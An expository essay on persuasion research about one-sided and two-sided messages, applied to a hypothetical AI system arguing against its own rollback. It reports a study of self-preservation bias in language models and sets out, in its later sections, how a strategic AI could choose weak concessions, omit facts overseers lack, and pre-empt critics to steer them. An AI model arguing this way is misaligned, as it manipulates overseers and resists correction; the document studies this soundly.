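# One-sided and two-sided messages in persuasion research and in advocacy by AI systems

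## One-sided and two-sided messages, and AI systems that argue a case

In persuasion research, a one-sided message gives only arguments for its conclusion, while a two-sided message also mentions arguments against it. Since the 1940s, researchers have given some people a one-sided message and others a two-sided message on the same subject, then compared how far each group's opinions moved. The results interest advertisers and public health campaigners. More recently, they have also interested the people who build and supervise AI systems, because these systems now write arguments for large audiences and sometimes give advice about decisions that concern the systems themselves. Someone who distrusts that advice might want to require it to include opposing arguments.

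### The forms of message

A refutational two-sided message tries to rebut the opposing arguments it mentions, while a nonrefutational one leaves them unanswered. In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe considered the contrast between "one-sided" and "two-sided" too blunt, because an arguer who merely mentions an objection has done nothing to defend the view under attack. In *Testing a model of message sidedness*, Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990) compared one-sided messages with both two-sided forms and found the refutational form the most persuasive. They used 17 different messages to check that the result did not depend on the wording of one.

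The writer of a two-sided message has taken a side and wants the reader to take it too, although the term "two-sided" suggests neutrality. A neutral summary of a dispute would set out the considerations in proportion to their weight, whichever side they favored. A two-sided message needs only one opposing argument, and the writer chooses which one.

### The rollback memo

A hypothetical case shows the difference. A group of hospitals uses an AI system to schedule its operating theatres. Four months after an update, the system books two operations into the same theatre on the same morning. The managers are the system's overseers, meaning people or institutions with authority to direct, correct or stop an AI system. They plan to roll back the update, but first they ask the system for its view, and it argues against the rollback.

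As a one-sided message, its memo might read:

> The current version should stay in service. It has cut the average wait for surgery by 11 percent, and engineers have corrected the error behind last week's double booking. A rollback would leave staff scheduling by hand for two days.

As a nonrefutational two-sided message:

> The earlier version ran for fourteen months without a double booking. The current version has cut the average wait for surgery by 11 percent, and engineers have corrected the error behind last week's double booking. The current version should stay in service.

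As a refutational two-sided message:

> The earlier version ran for fourteen months without a double booking, but it scheduled only four theatres. The hospitals now have eleven, so that record is a poor guide to how it would do today. The current version has cut the average wait for surgery by 11 percent, and engineers have corrected the error that caused last week's double booking. The current version should stay in service.

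The recommendation is the same in each memo. The nonrefutational memo presents the fourteen clean months as a concession, an admission that a point against the arguer's view has some force. The refutational memo also mentions those months, but its next clause takes away most of their force.

Suppose that every sentence in these memos is true, but that none of them mentions two double bookings in the hospitals' records. Nurses noticed these in the month before the fault and fixed them by hand, and nobody has worked out whether the same error caused them. A manager would probably want to know this before deciding. The system could add the fourteen months to its memo, with or without a rebuttal, and the manager would still not know about the double bookings.

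Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested how AI models argue when their own replacement is at issue. They gave 23 models 1,000 generated scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace one AI system with another. Each model judged each scenario twice with identical test scores, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The replacement always scored better on average, by up to five percentage points. A model could reasonably decide that such a small gain was or wasn't worth the trouble of switching, but its answer should not depend on which system it is playing. The researchers counted the scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old one and installing the new system when it played the new one. For 13 of the 23 models, this happened in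 more than 40 percent of scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4.

The models' reasons are more informative than the rates. When playing the system in use, the biased models often cited switching costs, operational risks or "proven reliability", none of which the scenario had mentioned. When playing the replacement, they dismissed the same costs as negligible. These reversals were most common when the two systems had almost the same score, which left the most room for argument. The hospital case is different in some ways, since a rollback restores an older system and the models in the experiment were playing roles assigned by a prompt. Still, an overseer who receives a single memo sees only one of the two roles. The remark about switching costs may look sensible in that memo, and the overseer cannot see that the same model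 would have dismissed those costs in the other role.

### The counterevidence rule

One response is a counterevidence rule, which would require an AI system arguing for a view to also present evidence or arguments against it. Developers already have guidelines that come close. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says the model should offer balanced perspectives where relevant. On controversial topics, this is a default that a business building on the model can switch off, for instance to produce one-sided material for debate practice. OpenAI wants its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda" and to default to objectivity.

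Anthropic's document also covers a case similar to the rollback memo. The company commits to seeking Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it, and it allows Claude to express strong disagreement with a correction through legitimate channels, but not to deceive or manipulate the people who oversee it. An AI system that argues against its own rollback may therefore be doing something its developer has invited, provided it argues without deception or manipulation.

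The one-sided memo breaks the counterevidence rule, and both two-sided memos satisfy it, at least if one opposing point is enough. Obeying the rule might make the advocacy balanced if the system is trying to help the managers decide well and had neglected the case for the rollback. The rule is more doubtful as a check on a strategic arguer, one that chooses what to say for its effect on the audience's belief, whether or not that belief becomes more accurate. Such an arguer will look for the opposing point that least weakens its case. If rebutting an objection also persuades people, it would have included one without any rule.

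In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle advised the first speaker in a debate to present his own case and then refute the other side's arguments in advance. If the other side has many different arguments, he should start with those. A later speaker should begin by attacking the opposing speech, either all of it or its "most important, successful, or vulnerable points", to make room in the audience's minds for his own. Aristotle offered this as advice on winning. Attacking the most important points would often serve the audience as well, but attacking the most vulnerable ones might not.

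### Persuasiveness, apparent fairness and accuracy

A reader who calls the refutational memo "better" than the one-sided memo could mean that it is more persuasive, moving the managers further towards keeping the current version. The reader could also mean that it seems fairer, so that the managers rate it as more even-handed or its author as more trustworthy, or that it improves accuracy by bringing the managers' belief closer to what all the evidence supports. People easily confuse these meanings, and understanding most of the disagreement about counterevidence rules requires distinguishing them.

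Suppose that all the evidence in the hospitals' records, properly weighed, makes it 70 percent likely that the rollback is the safer choice. After reading the refutational memo, one manager drops from 60 percent to 35, and another drops from 95 to 75. The memo has persuaded both of them, by 25 and 20 points, and both may well describe it as fair. But the first manager went from 10 points away from what the evidence supports to 35 points away, while the second went from 25 points away to 5. An experimenter who recorded only the change of opinion, or only the ratings of fairness, could not tell that the memo had misled one manager and corrected the other.

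Recent experiments suggest that an AI system's persuasiveness is a poor guide to whether its claims are accurate or inaccurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far it changed people's minds better than the number of accurate claims did, which suggests that the quantity of claims matters whether or not they are true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) estimates that an AI system with every feature chosen for persuasive effect would shift opinions by 15.9 percentage points on average, in conversations with about 22 checkable claims each. The researchers warn that such systems may supply a good deal of inaccurate information. After allowing for the total number of claims, however, they found no evidence that more inaccurate claims went with more persuasion.

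Another, older standard for judging arguments concerns the arguer's conduct. O'Keefe's 2002 paper draws on a school of argumentation theory in which anyone who puts forward a view must defend it if the other party asks. The refutational memo does best by that standard because its author answers an objection. The nonrefutational memo is somewhat evasive, though perhaps less dubious than ignoring the objection altogether. O'Keefe concluded that good conduct of this kind generally does not make an arguer less persuasive.

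That is reassuring about a debate in which an opponent is present and picks the objections, but in a memo the arguer both picks the objection and writes the reply. The system in the hospital case meets its obligation to defend its view against the fourteen clean months, yet nobody raises the two bookings that the nurses caught. The nonrefutational memo is evasive, but it at least gives the managers a fact without arguing for or against it, so they can decide for themselves how much it matters. Which memo leaves them better informed depends on how good the rebuttal is, and counting the sides mentioned cannot show that.

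### Effect sizes, averages and intervals

Most of the evidence on message sidedness comes from experiments that compare one-sided and two-sided versions of a message. Researchers summarise each result as an effect size, which measures how much the versions differed in persuasiveness. The effect size r is a correlation from -1 to 1, and here positive values mean that the two-sided message persuaded more. For example, if 100 people read each version and half of the 200 end up agreeing with the conclusion, an r of 0.10 means that 55 readers of the two-sided version agreed, compared with 45 readers of the one-sided version.

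This kind of effect size measures the difference in persuasiveness between messages. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, complain that readers often take a small value to mean that persuasion hardly works. If two messages are both highly effective, the effect size is close to zero. Two versions of the rollback memo could differ very little in persuasiveness even if each persuaded the managers against the rollback.

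The result of a single experiment may depend on its topic, its wording or chance differences in who took part. In a meta-analysis, researchers collect the experiments on a question and average their effects, usually giving more weight to the larger studies. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the plausible range for that average, while a 95 percent prediction interval gives the range in which the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. Adding more studies tends to narrow the confidence interval, but the prediction interval may stay wide however many there are, because the true effect may differ from one topic or audience to the next.

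The confidence interval and the prediction interval can lead to different advice. O'Keefe and Hoeken compared messages that tell a story with messages that do not, and calculated an average r of 0.067 in favour of the story. The confidence interval ran from 0.028 to 0.105, all above zero, so stories do seem to persuade slightly better on average. But the prediction interval ran from -0.107 to 0.237, so the story could easily be the worse choice in the next campaign. Of the 30 message design choices they reviewed, 28 had a prediction interval that included both negative and positive values.

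Sidedness is one of the 28. Across 107 effect sizes from experiments with about 20,000 participants, it made practically no difference on average whether a message was one-sided or two-sided (mean r = -0.002, confidence interval -0.035 to 0.030). The prediction interval was much wider, from -0.277 to 0.273. On the scale of the imaginary experiment above, the next study could plausibly find 64 people in 100 agreeing after the two-sided message and 36 after the one-sided message, or the reverse. Some of that spread arises because 42 of the comparisons used refutational messages and 65 used nonrefutational ones, and the two forms have opposite effects.

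## What the meta-analyses found, and for which audiences

### An Army experiment in 1945

In early 1945, the US Army received reports that optimism about an early end to the war was hurting morale, so it issued a directive to impress on the troops how much fighting remained. The people who produced the Army's orientation programmes often argued about how to present such a case. If most of the evidence supports a conclusion, mentioning the arguments against it may only raise doubts. But if the speaker ignores those arguments, soldiers who already disagree may spend the whole talk rehearsing their own objections. Some producers also thought the men had a right to hear everything relevant.

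Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield tested one-sided and two-sided messages on soldiers in training and published the results in a chapter of *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949), reprinted in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). They recorded two versions of a radio talk in which a commentator concluded that the war against Japan would last at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided version ran about 15 minutes and covered the distances in the Pacific, Japan's stockpiles, the size of the army that American troops had not yet fought, and the determination of the Japanese people. The two-sided version added four minutes on points such as American naval superiority and Japan's shipping losses. It did not give the two sides equal time or make the strongest case for a short war. In effect, the commentator argued that the war would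 be long despite these advantages, which puts the talk somewhere between the refutational and nonrefutational forms.

The researchers randomly chose platoons from each of eight companies, so that eight platoons heard the one-sided talk, eight heard the two-sided talk and eight heard neither. To hide the study's purpose, they first asked the men how long the Pacific war would last as part of what looked like a general War Department survey. A week later, they repeated the question in a second questionnaire, supposedly about the men's orientation meetings. Both were anonymous, so the researchers matched them by details such as date of birth. This left 625 men, with 214 in each group that heard a talk and 197 in the control group.

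The researchers counted a man as having changed his mind if his estimate moved by at least half a year. For each group, they subtracted the percentage who moved to a shorter estimate from the percentage who moved to a longer one, then subtracted the same figure for the control group. Both talks worked well, and about equally so. Weighted by group size, the published figures give a net shift of about 40 percentage points for the one-sided talk and 42 for the two-sided talk.

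Japan surrendered in August 1945, about three months after Germany. Most military experts had thought the evidence favoured a long war, so the commentator's conclusion was reasonable in April. Still, both talks moved men away from what turned out to be the right answer, and the researchers counted this as success. Nearly all researchers in this field score messages the same way, by how far they move people towards the message's conclusion.

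### Thirty men in each group

The experiment is better known for its comparisons between groups of soldiers. The two-sided talk did better by 12 percentage points among men who had expected the war to last less than two years, and so disagreed with the commentator. The one-sided talk did better by 29 points among men who already expected at least two years. Schooling also seemed to matter. The two-sided talk did better by 14 points among high school graduates, and the one-sided talk by 15 points among non-graduates.

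The chapter in Schramm also divides the men by prior opinion and education together, and one group accounts for nearly all of what look like two separate findings. The figures are net percentages of men who moved to a longer estimate, after subtracting the change in the control group.

| Schooling and first estimate | One-sided talk | Two-sided talk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates who expected a short war | 30 | 44 | +14 |
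| Graduates who expected a long war | 39 | 54 | +15 |
| Non-graduates who expected a short war | 44 | 51 | +7 |
| Non-graduates who expected a long war | 64 | -3 | -67 |

The two-sided talk did better in three of the four groups. In the fourth, men who had not finished high school and already agreed with the commentator, the one-sided talk did better. Its advantage there was so large that it also did better among all the men who already agreed, and among all those who had not finished high school. The researchers did not report the size of the fourth group, but their other figures imply roughly 30 men for each talk.

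The researchers warned that results for such small groups were very unstable, but they thought this one was unlikely to be an accident. They calculated that chance would produce so large a difference less than one time in 100. That calculation is somewhat suspect because the group stood out after the researchers had divided the men in several ways, and some group will usually stand out. It also compares simple percentages, as though each man had been assigned to a talk separately, when whole platoons listened together. Men in one platoon talk to each other and hear the same news, so 30 men from eight platoons provide less evidence than 30 men picked one at a time.

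The result may still be real. Hovland and his colleagues suggested that these men might never have considered the strong points on the other side, so the talk gave them reasons for doubt that they would not have thought of themselves. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after the fact, to explain the behaviour of about 60 people.

Neither talk mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan, because the Army could take no position on it. The men already knew of this possibility, and they heard the talks less than a week after the Soviet government announced that it would not renew its nonaggression pact with Japan. When asked which important facts were missing, 23 percent of those who had heard the two-sided talk wrote in Soviet help, compared with 13 percent of those who had heard the one-sided talk. Among men who expected a short war and were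 counting on a great deal of Soviet help, 37 percent thought the two-sided talk did a good job of giving the facts, compared with 53 percent for the one-sided talk.

The researchers concluded that a talk which seems to cover both sides must include every important opposing argument the audience knows about, or it may "boomerang". Their figures support a milder version. Even among the men counting on Soviet help, the two-sided talk changed more minds than the one-sided talk, 43 percent against 36. That 7-point lead was smaller than the 16-point lead among the other men who had expected a short war, but with about 70 to 90 men in each group, chance could easily explain the difference. The evidence that men noticed the omission and rated the talk lower for it is stronger than the evidence that the omission made the talk much less persuasive. They could notice it only because they had read about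 the Soviet Union in the news. In the hospital case, the managers have never heard of the two double bookings that the nurses caught, so leaving them out of the memo doesn't carry the same risk.

Later accounts soon left out the warning about small groups. When the Social Science Research Council announced the book in June 1949, it reported that including the other side's arguments worked better for men "of greater intellectual ability", whatever their initial position. Cohen (1964), in *The Communication*, concluded from the same figures that choosing between the two kinds of message requires knowing the audience's education and existing beliefs. McGraw Hill's textbook outline, *The Evolution of Theory and Research on Persuasion*, still states that two-sided messages are more effective with people who initially disagree. The advice probably lasted partly because it sounds sensible.

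### Separate averages for the two forms

Mike Allen's *Meta-Analysis Comparing the Persuasiveness of One-Sided and Two-Sided Messages* (1991) combined 26 studies with 7,547 participants and found a small overall advantage for two-sided messages (r = 0.041). The direction of the effect depended on whether the two-sided message refuted the opposing arguments. In 19 studies of refutational messages, the average r was 0.076 in favour of the two-sided version. In six studies of nonrefutational messages, it was -0.060, meaning the one-sided version was slightly more persuasive.

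Different researchers ran the refutational and nonrefutational studies, on different topics, and any of those differences might explain the result. A 1987 meta-analysis by Sally Jackson and Allen had already pointed to the same pattern, and Allen and colleagues designed the 17-message experiment of 1990 to check it by testing all the forms together. The refutational form did best, and the nonrefutational form did worse than the one-sided form, as predicted. The effects were consistent across the 17 messages. This is better evidence than the comparison between studies, because the same researchers used the same procedure for each form.

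O'Keefe's larger meta-analysis, *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999), found nearly the same averages. As he reported in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, the average was 0.08 across 42 studies of refutational messages and -0.05 across 65 studies of nonrefutational ones. The two meta-analyses probably share many experiments, so they aren't independent confirmations. But the later one included far more studies of nonrefutational messages and still found a small disadvantage for them.

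O'Keefe found that in consumer advertising, admitting a drawback and leaving it unanswered did not carry the same persuasive penalty. One possible reason is that people expect advertisements to be one-sided and find an admission refreshing. Martin Eisend explored this idea in a later meta-analysis of advertising. A memo to a hospital's managers is not an advertisement, but they might think an AI system is trying to sell them something if it defends its own place in the hospital.

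The overall averages in these meta-analyses are not very informative, because they depend mostly on which kind of message researchers chose to study. Allen's was 0.041, and O'Keefe and Hoeken got -0.002 when they reanalysed O'Keefe's 107 comparisons. About three-quarters of Allen's studies used refutational messages, compared with about two-fifths of O'Keefe's, so the lower average need not mean that the advantage of two-sided messages disappeared as the evidence grew. If refutational messages average 0.08 and nonrefutational ones average -0.05, then 42 of the first and 65 of the second will average almost exactly zero.

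For a counterevidence rule, the difference in persuasiveness between rebutting an opposing argument and only mentioning it matters more than how either compares with a one-sided message. Suppose the rule requires an AI system to mention an opposing argument but lets the system choose how. A strategic system that knows these averages will rebut whatever it mentions, and will persuade slightly more than it would without the rule. A system that mentions the argument and leaves the reader to weigh it will persuade slightly less. The rule alone therefore gives a small advantage to the system that concedes least.

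### What an r of 0.08 amounts to

The usual way to convert a correlation into rates of agreement assumes that equal numbers of people read each message and that half of all readers agree. The correlation then equals the difference between the two rates. An r of 0.08 means that about 54 in 100 readers agree after the refutational message, compared with 46 in 100 after the one-sided message. For the nonrefutational form, an r of -0.05 means that about 47.5 in 100 agree, compared with 52.5 after the one-sided message.

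The figures of 54 and 46 in 100 assume that half of all readers agree. If only one reader in ten is persuaded overall, the same r of 0.08 means that about 12 in 100 readers of the refutational message are persuaded, compared with 8 in 100 readers of the one-sided message. Most experimenters also record opinions on a rating scale instead of asking for a yes or no. If those ratings follow a bell curve, about 53 in 100 readers of the refutational message would score above the overall average, compared with 47 in 100 for the one-sided message. So 54 against 46 fairly represents the size of the effect, but the exact percentages in a real audience will probably differ.

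O'Keefe and Hoeken suggest picturing these numbers on a scale like IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On that scale, an r of 0.10 would be a difference of three points in persuasiveness between two messages, and an r of 0.08 would be about two and a half. They also warn that the published averages may be too high, since studies that found smaller effects may have been less likely to end up in the meta-analyses.

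An effect this small is hard to detect in a single experiment. A researcher needs roughly 1,200 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.08, and the 107 comparisons averaged fewer than 190 participants each. An experiment of that size would detect the effect only about one time in five. Someone who reads a few studies of message sidedness will therefore probably find that they disagree, or that most report no difference, even if the average is right.

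Whether a memo is one-sided or refutational will seldom change a single manager's decision. But O'Keefe and Hoeken point out that small differences can matter at scale or in a close election. They can therefore matter for an AI system that writes to millions of people, and for the company that decides which form of argument the system should prefer.

### Educated, opposed and well-informed audiences

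In the claim that "informed" audiences prefer to hear both sides, "informed" can mean having more schooling, already disagreeing with the message, or knowing the specific opposing arguments. These groups overlap only loosely. For example, a soldier who left school at 14 but follows the Pacific war closely may know more about Japanese shipping losses than a graduate does.

The claim about schooling is the weakest. Its main support is the 1945 experiment, in which the two-sided talk did better among graduates and also among the non-graduates who disagreed with the commentator, who were most of the non-graduates. The reversal among non-graduates came entirely from the talk's poor result with those who agreed with him, about 30 of whom heard it.

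The evidence that prior opinion matters is stronger. Allen's 1991 meta-analysis found an average r of 0.082 for audiences unfavourable to the conclusion and 0.002 for favourable ones. The wartime researchers reported a difference in the same direction, and it makes sense that people with objections in mind would want to hear them answered. But the results within each set varied by more than chance would explain, so something besides prior opinion was affecting them, possibly the form of the message. If researchers who studied hostile audiences more often wrote refutational messages, the advantage for those audiences would appear even if their hostility made no difference. The figure for unfavourable audiences is almost the same as the figure for refutational messages, which may be a sign of this overlap.

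The claim about familiarity with the opposing arguments seems the most promising of the three, although the direct evidence is thin. According to Cohen, work published by Thistlethwaite and Kamenetzky in 1955 found that a message changed fewer opinions when it included opposing facts the audience hadn't known, and that leaving out well-known opposing facts also weakened it. The Soviet omission in the 1945 experiment fits the second finding, and the explanation that Hovland and his colleagues offered for the non-graduates fits the first. On this account, the arguer should raise the objections that people already have and leave out the rest. That would make the message more persuasive, but it would withhold the facts the audience doesn't know, which are the ones it most needs to be told.

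The reanalysis by O'Keefe and Hoeken gives a further reason for caution about all such claims. They tested whether the effects of message choices became larger or more predictable when researchers specified one feature of the message or audience, and then two together. Across all the message choices in their review, they calculated prediction intervals for 214 pairs of features, and 211 of those intervals included both positive and negative values. For sidedness, they had enough studies to examine 28 of these pairs, so for at least 25 of them, a new study in the specified circumstances could plausibly favour either the one-sided or the two-sided message. O'Keefe and Hoeken leave open that subtler conditions, or combinations of three or four, might make the effects larger or more predictable.

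There is little evidence that informed audiences generally prefer two-sided messages. People who disagree with the speaker may respond somewhat better to them, and people who know of an objection may notice if the speaker leaves it out. There is little reason to expect education alone to make a difference.

If the claim were true, a counterevidence rule that required an AI system to mention opposing arguments would push it towards the form of message most persuasive to the people meant to check it. Overseers of AI systems tend to be educated, and an overseer who is considering a rollback already leans against the system's view. The wartime researchers would have recommended a two-sided talk for the managers in the hospital case. The evidence isn't strong enough to say that such a rule has this effect. It also gives no reason to think that educated or sceptical overseers are less open to a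 refutational memo than other people are.

### How well the average predicts the next message

The prediction interval for sidedness, from -0.277 to 0.273, covers both refutational and nonrefutational messages. The average effects of the two forms differ by 0.13. With 42 comparisons of one form and 65 of the other, this difference accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in the true effects, and the rest is variation within each form. If refutational messages vary about as much as nonrefutational ones do, the prediction interval for refutational messages alone runs from roughly -0.17 to 0.33, which is almost as wide as the interval for both forms together.

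This estimate comes from the published averages and depends on that assumption, but it agrees with the general pattern. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated prediction intervals for 93 sets of studies that shared one feature of the message or audience, and 90 of the intervals included both positive and negative values.

In the imaginary experiment with 100 readers for each message, an interval from -0.17 to 0.33 means that the next refutational message could plausibly win by 66 readers to 34 or lose by 42 to 58. If the true effects follow a bell curve, a refutational message would be better than a one-sided message about three times in four. A nonrefutational message, though worse on average, would still be better than a one-sided message about one time in three.

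O'Keefe and Hoeken would tell someone who must choose a form without testing it to "play the odds" and choose the version that does better on average, while expecting a small gain at best and sometimes a loss. The average is less useful to an arguer who can try both versions on a sample of the intended audience, as a large advertiser can and as the operator of an AI system with many users could. On some topics the refutational version may do far better than its average advantage of 0.08. On others the one-sided version may win, and a counterevidence rule would then make the arguer less persuasive.

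It's also hard to tell from a single experiment which topics those are. Most experimenters write one message of each type, which O'Keefe and Hoeken compare to studying the difference between men and women by testing one man and one woman. If the two-sided message is more persuasive, that may be because its objection was easy to answer or because its author wrote a better opening paragraph. Allen and colleagues are an exception because they used 17 messages, and their consistent results are somewhat at odds with the wide variation that O'Keefe and Hoeken found. Messages written for one project and tested with one procedure may vary less than messages written by dozens of research teams over half a century. Anyone who uses two-sided messages outside the laboratory, in a hospital for example, should expect the wider variation.

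Some message choices affect persuasion more dependably than sidedness does. O'Keefe and Hoeken also reanalysed 31 comparisons between messages with more and less evidence. The average r was 0.225 in favour of more evidence, with a prediction interval from 0.040 to 0.395, so a new study would very probably find an effect in the same direction. Only one other choice out of the 30 had a prediction interval entirely above zero. In the recent experiments with AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims also predicted persuasion. A strategic arguer who may say only true things would probably gain more from adding evidence for its own side than from changing how it handles opposing arguments. A rule that requires one opposing argument would still let it add that evidence.

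### A vaccine trial with all three forms

The 1945 researchers gave out their second questionnaire as soon as the talk ended, so they didn't test how well its effect survived a counterargument. Lumsdaine and Irving Janis tested this in an experiment published in 1953. Cohen recounts that they gave people a one-sided or a two-sided message arguing that the Soviet Union would be unable to produce atomic bombs for many years. A week later, half of each group heard a message arguing the opposite. The two original messages were equally persuasive among people who heard no reply, but the two-sided message left people more resistant to the opposing message when they heard one. Which form works better may therefore depend on what the audience hears afterwards, which an experiment that stops after one message can't show.

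Okuno, Arai and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Refutational Two-Sided Messages on Attitudes Toward Novel Vaccines*, tested the three forms and a later attack in one trial. In December 2020, they recruited 1,184 people from an online panel in Japan and asked them to imagine being offered a vaccine. Some imagined an ordinary influenza injection, others a nasal influenza vaccine not yet introduced in Japan, and others a vaccine against a "novel severe infectious disease", which the researchers told them was fictitious.

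All participants read a message about the benefits of the vaccine. The one-sided version covered only the benefits. The nonrefutational version added that an estimated 15 to 30 percent of recipients have side effects. The refutational version gave the same figure, then explained that most side effects are mild and pass within a few days and that serious ones are very rare. Participants then rated their willingness to be vaccinated on a scale from 1 to 5, read an attack message about side effects, and rated their willingness again.

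The researchers compared the one-sided and two-sided messages for the fictitious disease, which about 400 people read about. Willingness was lower in the one-sided group than in either two-sided group. After the attack message, it fell further in the one-sided group but rose in both two-sided groups. Anxiety about side effects rose in the one-sided group and fell in the others.

The result for refutational messages is consistent with the average effects in the meta-analyses, but the result for nonrefutational messages is not. A bare statement that up to 30 percent of recipients have side effects should have made the message somewhat less persuasive. Instead, people who read it were more willing to be vaccinated than those who had read only about the benefits. This result is not very surprising given the wide prediction interval for sidedness, and it doesn't overturn an average across 65 studies.

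The attack message probably explains part of it. By the end of the trial, everyone had read about the side effects, but only the one-sided group had first heard of them from the attack. Those people might reasonably have wondered why the first message hadn't mentioned them. No group read one of the three messages and then gave a second rating without reading the attack, so the trial cannot separate this effect from people simply changing their minds between the two ratings. Nor can it explain why willingness already differed overall. The trial also used only one wording of each form, and the figure of 15 to 30 percent may have sounded low to people who had feared worse.

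Okuno and colleagues prefer the refutational form because its readers scored highest on a measure of anticipated regret. That measure is hard to interpret. The researchers define it as the regret people would feel if they were vaccinated and suffered side effects, but they later treat a high score as a reason to get vaccinated, which would make sense only if it measured regret at having refused. They also reported that both two-sided forms had a clear advantage over the one-sided message in willingness to be vaccinated, with no significant difference between the two. A health authority could apparently have stated this vaccine's risk plainly and left people to judge it, with no loss in willingness.

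## Why admitting a counterpoint can make an argument more persuasive

In the Japanese vaccine trial, the attack message worked only on people who had not already heard about the side effects. An experiment like that shows that a message worked, but not why. Psychologists have four main explanations for how an arguer can gain by mentioning a point against its own view. These explanations matter for a counterevidence rule because each would lead a strategic arguer to choose a different point. In the hospital case, a system needs to raise an objection the managers already know in order to look honest, but it needs one close to what the nurses will say in order to protect its case from them.

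### Credibility and expected bias

According to the discounting hypothesis, people expect a disputed question to have two sides. If a speaker gives only one, they suspect the speaker is hiding the other or doesn't know it, and they give less weight to everything the speaker says. Answering an objection removes both suspicions. A speaker who raises an objection without answering it seems less secretive, but listeners may wonder whether there is an answer. That could explain why nonrefutational messages do slightly worse than one-sided ones on average.

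People's ratings of speakers' credibility only partly fit this account. *Playing with Fire* (Stanchi, 2008), a review of persuasion research for lawyers, reports that on political and social subjects, refutational messages made the speaker more credible than one-sided messages did, while nonrefutational messages, which leave the counterpoint unanswered, made no difference. In advertising, only nonrefutational messages raised credibility. This may be because people see a seller's rebuttal as part of the sales pitch.

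Stanchi also discusses a study of expert readers in which James Stratman asked attorneys to think aloud while they wrote briefs for an appeal, and court clerks to do the same while they read them. In the case, a mining company was contesting a rule that it must deposit the amount of a fine before it could appeal. The clerks found the mostly one-sided briefs unfair and eventually dismissed about 70 percent of the supporting cases as irrelevant or inapplicable. Stanchi doubts that one-sidedness was the main reason, and the clerks may just have been reacting to bad arguments. The company's lawyer did discuss the cases against his client, but he never explained why the differences he pointed out should change the result, and he was rude about the lower court.

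Attribution research, which studies how people explain one another's behaviour, gives a more exact account of when a speaker gains trust. Listeners ask why the speaker is taking a position. They learn little if the speaker's background or audience would explain it. When the speaker goes against those pressures, the most likely explanation is that the facts support the position.

In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken ran an experiment using a political candidate's speech against a company that was polluting a river. They told some people that the candidate's background or audience was pro-business, and others that it was pro-environment. The same speech changed more opinions when people expected the candidate to side with business, and those people also judged the candidate less biased.

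It is often reasonable to give more weight to an argument that goes against the speaker's apparent interest. Suppose a hospital manager thinks that keeping an AI system in service and rolling it back are equally likely to be the safer choice. The manager believes the system would argue for staying in service 95 percent of the time when staying is safer and 80 percent of the time when a rollback is safer, and would otherwise argue for a rollback. Hearing the system argue for staying should raise the manager's probability that staying is safer from 50 percent to only 54 percent. Hearing it argue for a rollback should raise the probability that a rollback is safer from 50 percent to 80 percent.

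But the candidate's whole conclusion went against expectation, whereas in the refutational memo the system concedes fourteen clean months and then recommends exactly what the managers expected. They might still trust it more, reasoning that a dishonest system would have left out the earlier version's record. The less often a dishonest system would make the concession, the stronger that inference is. If the managers know that a rule requires every system to include an opposing point, they have little reason to treat the point as a sign of candour.

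A strategic arguer who wants credibility would therefore choose an objection that the audience would notice if it were missing, and that seems more damaging to admit than it is. The fourteen months fit well because the managers probably remember them. The arguer might also avoid admitting flaws that cast doubt on its competence. *How message appeals and prior product use influence information processing, risk perceptions* (VanDyke, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that a scientist who disclosed flaws seemed less expert but more honest and well-meaning. An AI system that managers rely on for its expertise might not want to seem less expert, even if it also seemed more honest.

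### Inoculation against a later objection

Overseers seldom base a decision on one memo. After reading it, they may talk to a nurse, an engineer or a rival supplier, and how the writer handled objections may affect how they interpret what they hear.

In Lumsdaine and Janis's experiment with messages about Soviet atomic bombs, the one-sided message lost nearly all its effect when people also heard an opposing message, while the two-sided message kept most of its effect. Among people who didn't hear the opposing message, the net share who moved towards the original conclusion was 64 percent after the one-sided version and 69 percent after the two-sided version. Among those who did hear it, the figures were 2 percent and 61 percent. The experiment took place before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, so the people who resisted the opposing message held on to a prediction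 that soon proved wrong.

William McGuire explained this kind of resistance by comparing it to vaccination. In inoculation, a person first meets a weakened form of an opposing argument together with a rebuttal. The argument makes them realise that their belief is open to attack. This realisation, which researchers call "threat", motivates them to look for replies, and the rebuttal supplies an example. When someone later makes the full argument, they have answers ready. Wood and Quinn (2003) note in *Forewarned and forearmed* that accounts of research on resistance often begin with McGuire's work.

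McGuire tested the idea on beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He reasoned that people have no practice defending such beliefs. One group read arguments supporting the belief. Another read an attack on it followed by a rebuttal, a third read an attack and wrote their own rebuttal, and a fourth read nothing. All four groups then read an attack. As Stanchi recounts, those who had read a prepared rebuttal resisted best, followed by those who had written one. Those who had read supporting arguments resisted about as well as those who had read nothing. In a later experiment, people who had read rebuttals of some attacks also resisted attacks the rebuttals had not covered.

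For the hospital, this suggests a very different counterpoint from the fourteen clean months. Suppose the system writes that staff sometimes adjust the schedule by hand, as they did with the earlier version, and that this usually takes a few minutes. That could all be true. But when a nurse later tells the managers that she caught two double bookings and fixed them by hand, they may feel they have already considered the point, even though the memo didn't mention double bookings. A strategic arguer who expects someone else to raise an objection would state it first, in a form weak enough to answer. If protection spreads to other objections, as in McGuire's later experiment, even a rebuttal about the fourteen months might make it slightly harder for the nurse to convince the managers.

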